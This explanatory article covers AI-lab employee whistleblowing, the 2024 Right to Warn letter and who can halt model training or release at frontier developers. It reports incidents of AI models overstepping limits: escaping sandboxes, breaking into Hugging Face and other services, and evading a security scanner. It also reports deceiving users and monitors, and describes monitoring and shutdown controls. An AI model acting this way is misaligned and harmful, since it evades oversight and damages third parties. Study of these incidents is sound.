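# Warning the public and halting work: how two employee powers at AI developers fit together

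## What did the right-to-warn letter ask for, and how does a warning differ from a halt?

An employee of an AI company who thinks a model is dangerous can warn a manager, the board, a regulator or a newspaper, who may or may not act on the information. The employee can also try to halt the training run, the model's internal use or its release until somebody has reviewed the danger. Unlike a warning, a halt itself stops the work, and people argue afterwards about whether the employee was right.

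OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the frontier developers discussed here, meaning firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon) trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks can give a company reasons to halt its work without giving ordinary employees the power to halt it.

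The usual model for the power to halt work is stop-work authority, which employers recognise in some hazardous industries, including offshore drilling and construction. Any worker, whatever their rank, may stop a job they believe is unsafe, and the job stays stopped until someone responsible has looked into it. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a halt right, a recognised authority to impose a halt that others must obey until review. If managers carry on despite a halt or a request for one, that is an override.

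The best-known demand by AI developers' own staff is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024 by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees. The letter called on AI companies to make four commitments to people who speak about risks, but it did not request a power to stop work.

### From exit paperwork to open letter

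The letter grew out of a dispute over what employees sign when they leave a job. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising it. The paperwork made clear that if he didn't sign, he would lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. He refused, and in a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he valued the stake at roughly US$1.7 million. That was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

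On 17 May, Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of these agreements. In a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2024), Piper wrote that the agreements barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. A second Vox story, excerpted by a blogger named Hasnain, quoted a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units.

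The secrecy clause barred people who had signed from telling outsiders what they had signed, so the terms stayed hidden until somebody refused them. Jeremy Schlatter, an early OpenAI employee, recalled that when the company released him from the ban on criticism, he still thought he could not mention that the ban had existed, and he wrote back to ask permission. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), collected his statement and many others that June.

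OpenAI backed down within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the apology. Vox then obtained company documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed, Gizmodo reported. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but it makes his claim not to have known less convincing. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, dated the provision to 2019. AIWI gives 2017, but the later date looks right, because Schlatter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a non-profit, and he had no equity to lose and no such threat in his papers.

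On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whatever they had or had not signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The exception, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), was any agreement in which the ban bound both sides. In some of the emails, OpenAI said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement, which falls short of cancelling it. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned in February and signed to keep the right to sell his equity, told TIME that he might still lose access to equity worth millions of dollars for giving an interview.

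The paperwork mattered more because people had criticisms to make. By the middle of May, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned that week, and OpenAI closed the team down. The team had worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Most employees still seemed content, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same week as the letter.

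OpenAI had fired two of the eight, reportedly for leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave a very different account, which thezvi summarised. He said he wrote a memo about the company's poor defences against espionage, sent it to the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned again. More than a week later, OpenAI had not publicly responded, so this is only his side of the dispute. The signatories evidently took the episode seriously, since Saunders told Business Insider that the firing of a colleague who had raised safety and security concerns, together with the exit agreements, led to the four principles.

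The exit agreements and Aschenbrenner's firing explain much of the letter. The agreements threatened former employees who might speak publicly. If Aschenbrenner's account is correct, he lost his job for raising a security problem internally, with the people who had a duty to oversee the company.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Seven gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. That makes eleven signatories from OpenAI, although the New York Times reported nine. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about at either of his employers.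 He signed because he thought any company trying to build such systems had to earn public trust, and because he did not want the appeal to single out OpenAI.

A commentary from CASMI, a centre for machine-intelligence safety at Northwestern University, called it baffling that people who feared real damage to society would write about a document they had signed instead of describing the danger. The complaint is partly fair, because the letter asks for the conditions under which people could warn and contains no specific warning. But Kokotajlo had pointed out in May that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, and such obligations prevent a detailed warning.

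### Why employees, and why the existing law fell short

The signatories argued that developers hold information nobody outside has about what their models can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In mid-2024, developers had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that bespoke corporate structures were enough to change this. OpenAI, with a non-profit board over a profit-seeking company, is the obvious example. Wainwright left that same month, saying that his faith in the structure had "significantly waned". The signatories concluded that, as long as no government oversees these companies effectively, their employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent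 employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be causing them.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that September that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The public might want to know about such weaknesses, but an engineer who reported them at the time might have struggled to name a law that the company had broken.

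Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, made the same point to reporters and compared the protections he wanted to fire alarms in schools. The gap he described is also a reason for ordinary safety regulation. Once the law imposes a safety duty, breaching it is illegal, and an employee who reports the breach has a better claim to existing whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the controversy over exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that new whistleblower legislation was necessary.

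In a statement that thezvi reprinted, Hilton wrote that the public had to rely mainly on the companies' voluntary commitments and had no good way of telling whether a company kept them. An employee who discovered a broken commitment, he argued, could turn only to the company that had broken it. On this view, employees' freedom to speak makes a voluntary safety framework somewhat more binding, because someone who knows the facts can report a breach.

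### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company promises not to enter into or enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit. The principle doesn't specify an audience, so it presumably covers criticism made to anyone.

The letter's financial protection covers only "vested" benefits, meaning those an employee has already earned. It would not have covered the equity, worth close to a million dollars, that was shortly due to vest when Aschenbrenner lost his job. (OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he declined.) But the wording does cover more than outright confiscation. OpenAI staff could sell their holdings only in sales that the company organised, and CNBC, in reporting that thezvi quoted, found at least two in which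 former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. A company that shut its critics out of such sales would leave them their equity but take away most of its use, and "hindering" a vested benefit seems a fair description of that.

The second principle obliges the company to facilitate a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, regulators, and an appropriate independent organisation with relevant expertise, but not with the general public. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees need not take the company's word that reports are untraceable. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline, which AIWI dates to April 2024. But a company hotline is an internal channel and does not by itself bring a concern to a regulator or an outside expert body. The signatories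 had some reason to insist on a protected process. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, the inquiry that cleared Altman to return to OpenAI's board in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share relevant information with the investigators.

The third principle adds the public to the audience for warnings. The company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected. How much this condition restricts staff depends on what counts as a trade secret, which the letter doesn't define. If the term covers only model weights, code and training methods, an employee can say that the company skipped a safety test without disclosing any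 of them. If it also covers test results, there is very little an insider could say that an outsider couldn't.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the model-evaluation organisation METR, said that in her experience confidentiality agreements were among the biggest obstacles to safety-related criticism of the companies. They cover anything a person observed on the inside, so a ban on disparagement only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information. She also listed pressures outside any contract, such as cooler relations with research collaborators or trouble for former colleagues. If she is right, OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 lifted the non-disparagement terms, which had caused more scandal, but left confidentiality, the more effective restriction, in place.

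The fourth principle, the one people argued about, covers confidential information. It asks the company to promise not to punish current or former staff for making confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed". Employees should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Once an adequate process exists for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, they should use it first. The signatories therefore accept an internal-first rule, which requires employees to use internal or confidential channels before going public. Until that process exists, employees would remain free to report their concerns to the public.

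If a developer opens a hotline to its own legal department and tells staff to use it before talking to anyone else, it has not yet met the letter's conditions for requiring them to report internally first. The process must be adequate and anonymous, and it must reach all three recipients. The developer cannot arrange this alone, because a regulator or an independent body must be willing to receive the reports. These conditions give a company that wants concerns raised privately a reason to build such a process. thezvi reports that Saunders and Ziegler both explained the letter as an attempt to get a working procedure created and used.

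It is unclear whether the principle lets employees disclose confidential information in the interim. Its first sentence concerns confidential information, but its last, on what employees may do in the meantime, mentions only "concerns". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI read the principle broadly and thought it a serious error. He wrote that disclosing confidential information from a frontier developer could itself be dangerous, and that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgement. He would have settled for protecting risk discussions that contain no confidential material, which is roughly what the first and third principles provide.

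"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter asks for, because staff must avoid unnecessary disclosure and must first try an adequate process where one exists. Achiam's objection about judgement is stronger, because the letter names nobody other than the employee to decide whether a disclosure was necessary or whether a process has failed. thezvi, who was far more sympathetic to the signatories, also concluded that the fourth principle went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate against leakers would be credible, and preferred that an employee who sees an extreme danger should break the rule and take the consequences. That asks a lot of the employee, and a general policy should not depend on people being as willing as Kokotajlo was to give up most of their family's wealth.

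### The same principles read against a halt

The right-to-warn letter does not compare warnings with halts, so the comparison here is an analysis of its text. The letter's four principles would require a company to leave people who speak out alone, to help carry their concerns to certain people, and to tolerate criticism, but they would not require anyone to stop anything. An employee who fully enjoyed all four could tell the board, a regulator and the newspapers that a training run was dangerous, and the run could still continue. A power to halt work would ask something different and larger of an employer, because other people would have to obey the employee, not just refrain from punishing him or her.

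Hilton called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework well drafted and thorough, but added that the teams applying it "may have little recourse" if the company gave them too little time to finish their work. A team in that position needs a delay. Hilton did not ask for the power to impose one, and instead proposed an assurance against retaliation for responsible disclosure. In his Senate testimony three months later, Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party testing before and after deployment, and an independent oversight organisation. A regulator with the results of that testing might well stop a release, but the employee's role would still be to supply information.

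It makes sense that the signers would think first of speech, because eight of the thirteen had already left the companies they named beside their signatures. The letter's principles cover "current and former employees" throughout. A former employee can still warn years after leaving but can't halt anything, so a halt right would have been useful only to the other five.

For employees who remain at the company, the financial protection in the first principle could cover halts if "stopping work over a risk-related concern" replaced "risk-related criticism." The protection would need to extend beyond vested equity, since a current employee could also lose the job, the next bonus, and unvested equity. It would probably also need a condition, because a halt costs the company money from the first hour, through idle computers or a late product, even when the employee is mistaken. A company might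 reasonably protect only halts that an employee calls honestly and on sensible grounds.

The second principle centers on anonymity, which is hard to preserve when an employee halts work. An employee can report a danger anonymously, but stopping a training run normally requires an act that colleagues can see, such as issuing a command from a personal account, withholding a signature or telling the team to stop. Few people have the necessary access, so colleagues can easily guess who it was, and whoever reviews the halt will want to question that person. A company could protect the employee by taking an anonymous report and having a safety officer impose the halt in his or her own name, but then the right to halt would belong to the officer, and the employee could still only warn.

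Being known to colleagues can even help an objector. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, in a public reply to Achiam, wrote that colleagues had brought her into discussions of coming launches to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or prevent a launch, and they trusted her to be reasonable. An anonymous objector could not have earned that trust. Askell had influence, but her account does not suggest that she could have stopped a launch her colleagues still wanted after hearing her concerns.

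On the third principle, a halt compares better than a warning. The proviso on trade secrets could rule out much of what an insider might say publicly, but it barely restricts an employee who stops a run, because the employee can explain the decision to reviewers who already have access to the secrets. Achiam's objection to the fourth principle has less force against a halt for the same reason. A mistaken halt is also easier to undo than a mistaken disclosure, because a manager can lift a halt the next morning but nobody can withdraw information once a newspaper's readers have seen it. The drawback of this discretion is that people outside may never learn that anyone called a halt, or that management overrode it.

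The fourth principle and the halt could connect here. The letter would protect public disclosure of confidential information after other processes have "failed", but it does not say when a process has failed. Kokotajlo's experience shows that this can be a matter of opinion. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, in a report that the NZ Herald carried, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed afterwards. Kokotajlo had taken his concern to the top of the company and received a favourable answer, so he and Altman would presumably have disagreed about whether the process had failed.

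A refused or overridden halt could provide a clearer test of whether a process has failed. A particular person makes the decision on a particular day, and an identifiable piece of work either stops or continues. A board member or a judge could check these facts afterwards, whereas a complaint that leaders did not take safety seriously enough is hard to check. An override alone does not show that the process failed, though, because overrides are sometimes correct. If a competent reviewer examines the concern, finds it mistaken and lets the run resume, the process has worked. A more defensible test would count a process as having failed when managers resume the work before the review is complete, or against the reviewer's finding.

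Even that version would miss some cases the signatories cared about. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after learning of the tests. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4-based release in early 2023. If Kokotajlo's version is right, Microsoft skipped a required review, and an employee who knew of it had something definite to report. But he describes no halt that management could have overridden,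 so a test of failure based on halts would also have to count skipped reviews.

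## Who can stop training or release at an AI developer today?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or their designee decides whether a dangerous model goes ahead, and the board can reverse the decision. Everyone else can supply evidence, make a recommendation or raise a concern. Hilton had commented on an earlier version of the framework in 2024. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its 1 September post *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model.

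### Who decides under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

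People have to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges first. It reads the test results and the plans for safeguards, and can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

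The group can therefore propose a halt but can't impose one. Leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI added that the group can't "filibuster" a launch by withholding its opinion, because leadership can decide without it. Since a committee of leaders can't insist on a delay, the testing teams that Hilton worried about can't either.

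OpenAI's board oversees its leadership and, where necessary, may reverse a decision or order a different course. It could therefore impose a halt that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had refused, or lift one that he had ordered. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. Zico Kolter, who heads the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI met certain conditions. That is a weaker power than ordering a halt, but the two descriptions are consistent if the committee can only request a delay and the full board can order one. Altman left the committee in 2024 but had rejoined the full board that March, so he would help review his own decisions. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

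The framework gives ordinary employees two entitlements. The first is to report a suspected violation, or a problem with how the company applies the framework, under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if the report proves right, but it doesn't promise to stop the work in the meantime. The second is to ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who knows what the group recommended, and can see what the company then did, can tell whether leadership overrode its advisers.

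When a danger develops suddenly, the report goes to the same people. The advisory group handles it urgently, and its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the other developer. Relaxing the requirements could therefore end a halt that began because safeguards fell short.

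### The other developers

The published policies of most of OpenAI's competitors make it hard to tell who could halt training or release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Most companies hedged on drastic steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and the reviewers often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto.

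Vague wording also makes a promise hard to enforce. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one and then continuing its work. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

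Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, for describing a dedicated executive responsible for risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning such a role without much detail, and the median score was zero. An employee's request for a halt would naturally go to this executive, but a company can appoint a risk officer without giving them the power to stop work. Anthropic's score is also for a policy it replaced in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

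OpenAI's framework gives ordinary employees no right to halt work, and the main findings of the review mention no such right at the other eleven companies, so probably no frontier developer has published one. However, the reviewers focused mostly on executives, auditors and boards, so confirming this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would require reading each company's current policy. The reviewers also scored what companies had written down, and a company may in practice allow its staff more or less than it has published.

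### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how these decisions happen. The first case involved a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong when a limited number of staff began using it. During one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. Another time, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

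OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action, then restored limited access. Its account attributes these decisions to "we" and doesn't mention an employee who objected or asked for the pause, though somebody must have noticed the behaviour and reported it. When the new monitor interrupts a session, the employee using the model reviews what it was doing and may let it continue if the alarm was false. In this one setting, an ordinary employee has a recognised power to end a halt.

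The next stoppages followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided job by job which could resume. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but this doesn't show whether the committee had any part in the stoppage.

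On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the pause might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

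Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, its president, defended the decision on social media, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said that until training runs met the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. These accounts describe employees as the people whose work management stopped. Some employees may have argued for the pause beforehand, but OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident, the test results on Astra and rapid progress in its own research.

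The August pause also shows that the instruction to "halt further development" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In July, safety experts were already asking whether the Hugging Face break-in meant that a model had crossed the Critical threshold. One definition of that threshold requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and one expert told Fortune that it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. After 7 August, OpenAI continued the Astra jobs that met its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of others waited for an upgrade.

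OpenAI can defend this, since the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and by 18 August it had at least described some. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still describing the update as future work. An employee could have made a reasonable argument from the text that all work on Astra had to stop, but nobody would have had to stop work while the company considered that argument.

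### The ability to stop a run and the authority to order it

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Somebody still needs the authority to use it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the order can come from "a person or monitoring system", which leaves open whether any researcher may give it or only a few people on duty.

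The difference between being able to stop a run and having the authority to stop it mattered in September. On the 20th, a model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. There was confusion about whether anyone ought to stop it, and it continued until somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Somebody was evidently able to end the run, so the delay came at least partly from uncertainty about whether to do it. OpenAI's new 35-second shutoff would have saved little of that time, because it only starts once someone has decided to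 use it.

OpenAI had published a rule for such situations a month earlier. When the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model. It isn't clear that the September alert belonged to the most serious class. If it did, the teams should have paused the run about two hours before it ended.

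This 30-minute rule is the closest thing to a halt right in anything OpenAI has published. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and team members don't have to persuade an executive first. But it falls well short in other respects, because the power belongs to particular teams and a monitoring system has to raise the alarm. A researcher who is troubled by something the monitor missed, or who thinks the whole training run is a mistake even though no single action has set off an alert, can only raise a concern like any other employee. The episode in September also suggests that a written expectation isn't enough, because people who are unsure of their authority will hesitate to stop expensive work when the loss from stopping it is immediate and obvious.

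After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes OpenAI's November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes it as the company's second pause in three months and reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI says its monitor detected the problem. As in August, the accounts describe the pause as the company's decision and don't mention an employee whose objection led to it.

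### Did an employee's objection stop anything?

One halt in 2026 has been credited partly to staff. At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched earlier that month. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributed the decision to "safety concerns that researchers raised during internal testing". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, as it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

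This is important evidence that researchers' findings can stop a release, even though the researchers had no formal veto. But "raised" is ambiguous. The researchers may have fought for the decision against managers who wanted to launch, or they may have handed over poor test results, as their job required, to managers who agreed at once. Altman's description favours the second reading. He told CNBC that the decision was made in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The account leaves out who made the final decision and what would have happened if leadership had disagreed with the researchers.

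Less information is available about Anthropic's halts. The company paused some of its evaluations and training environments in 2026. To strengthen security, it also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports the delay but doesn't say who ordered it or whether any employee had asked for it.

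That article retells an Axios report of 24 November 2026, which gives the best picture of what staff at the two companies want. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions told Axios that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers, or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees doubted that the companies could release such models safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate had moved on to whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only, and whether they should train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training halted.

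The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* presents this as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. This may oversimplify the dispute, since the researchers evidently disagree among themselves. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many employees favour a halt or how senior they are. Some staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report included no response from executives to that charge.

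Both companies replied to the report in general terms. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised after its recent stock market debut not to speed up training and deployment until the company was confident enough that the models were safe and under human control. These assurances concern how management will use its authority, and neither company offered employees a share of that authority. Insiders who want training to stop have to convince the same executives whose motives some of their colleagues distrust.

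Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Three of the year's incidents support this. The model that posted its results publicly was in limited internal use, the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing tests, and the one that reached an outside chatbot was still in training. All three incidents happened before release, so an employee who could veto only releases could not have prevented them.

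## How did AI developers change their rules on speaking out after the letter?

Employees who can't stop a training run have to get someone else to listen, and some AI developers have made that easier since the spring of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped most of their bans on criticism, opened anonymous reporting lines and published policies on raising concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the letter's four principles as a set. The letter was only partly responsible for the changes, because several began before it appeared and the law required others.

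### OpenAI

OpenAI answered the letter mostly by describing measures it already had. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members. OpenAI (2026) confirms that the hotline, called the Integrity Line, opened before the letter. The company had also backed down on its non-disparagement terms before the letter. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, deserves some credit for that change because he helped expose the terms by refusing to sign them.

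In July 2024 a different restriction came to light. Whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which draws on a Washington Post report, summarises their complaint. They said that workers could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements made workers waive their right to the payments federal law offers whistleblowers. These clauses would have discouraged even a confidential report to the government. The whistleblowers argued that this broke federal law and, if they were right, OpenAI had to remove the clauses whatever it thought of the right-to-warn letter.

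OpenAI (2024) published its first policy on raising concerns that October, after a public row over the non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls the row damaging and questions how much of the policy was public relations. But the three-page policy did contain real protections. Staff could report through a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, and the policy barred anyone at OpenAI from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The company promised not to retaliate even if a concern proved unfounded. The policy also named the SEC among the agencies staff could contact, which directly addressed the July complaint.

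OpenAI's 2024 policy was weak on the cases that worried the letter's signatories. If an employee reported a breach of the law or of a company safety policy, OpenAI treated the report as alleged misconduct and promised a fair and timely investigation. If an employee thought a planned launch was dangerous but it broke no rule, OpenAI treated this as a concern about a business decision and referred it to the team responsible for the subject. The complaint could therefore go to the people planning the launch.

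OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January 2026, largely fixes this, because an employee no longer has to show that anybody broke a rule. The policy created a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society (OpenAI, 2026). Examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's growing capabilities.

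OpenAI prefers that employees first raise such concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can go to its Compliance team at any time, by name or through the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already handling the concern, or take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the employee when the review ends.

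In this review, Compliance has to establish only whether the right people made the decision and had enough information, not whether they were right. The chief executive has the final say on dangerous models under the Preparedness Framework, so a chief executive who understood a danger and accepted it would seem to pass. OpenAI adds that where a decision rests on good intent, sound reasoning and informed debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable advice for most office disputes, but less helpful to a researcher who believes that a careful, well-informed committee is about to release something catastrophic.

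OpenAI's policy doesn't suspend the work while Compliance considers a concern, so a training run could finish before the review does. OpenAI says the process is a way to gather input for better decisions and isn't a formal investigation.

OpenAI's policy now forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct, a protection missing from the 2024 version, and it counts intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. If managers knowingly continued a training run in breach of the Preparedness Framework, a researcher who refused to work on it would have a good claim to protection. But the clause gives the researcher no power to stop anyone else's work, so the managers could give the job to somebody else. Most arguments about safety also concern whether the safeguards are good enough, and these rarely involve an intentional violation.

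### What OpenAI still forbids

The Integrity Line only partly meets the letter's request for a "verifiably anonymous" process. OpenAI says that it can't see metadata that would identify a reporter, and that it can ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. The policy cites no outside audit that would let an employee check these claims, though they may well be true. The details in a report can also help identify its author, for example if it describes a test that only five people saw. The main text of the new policy omits the 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, although OpenAI still promises to respect their anonymity.

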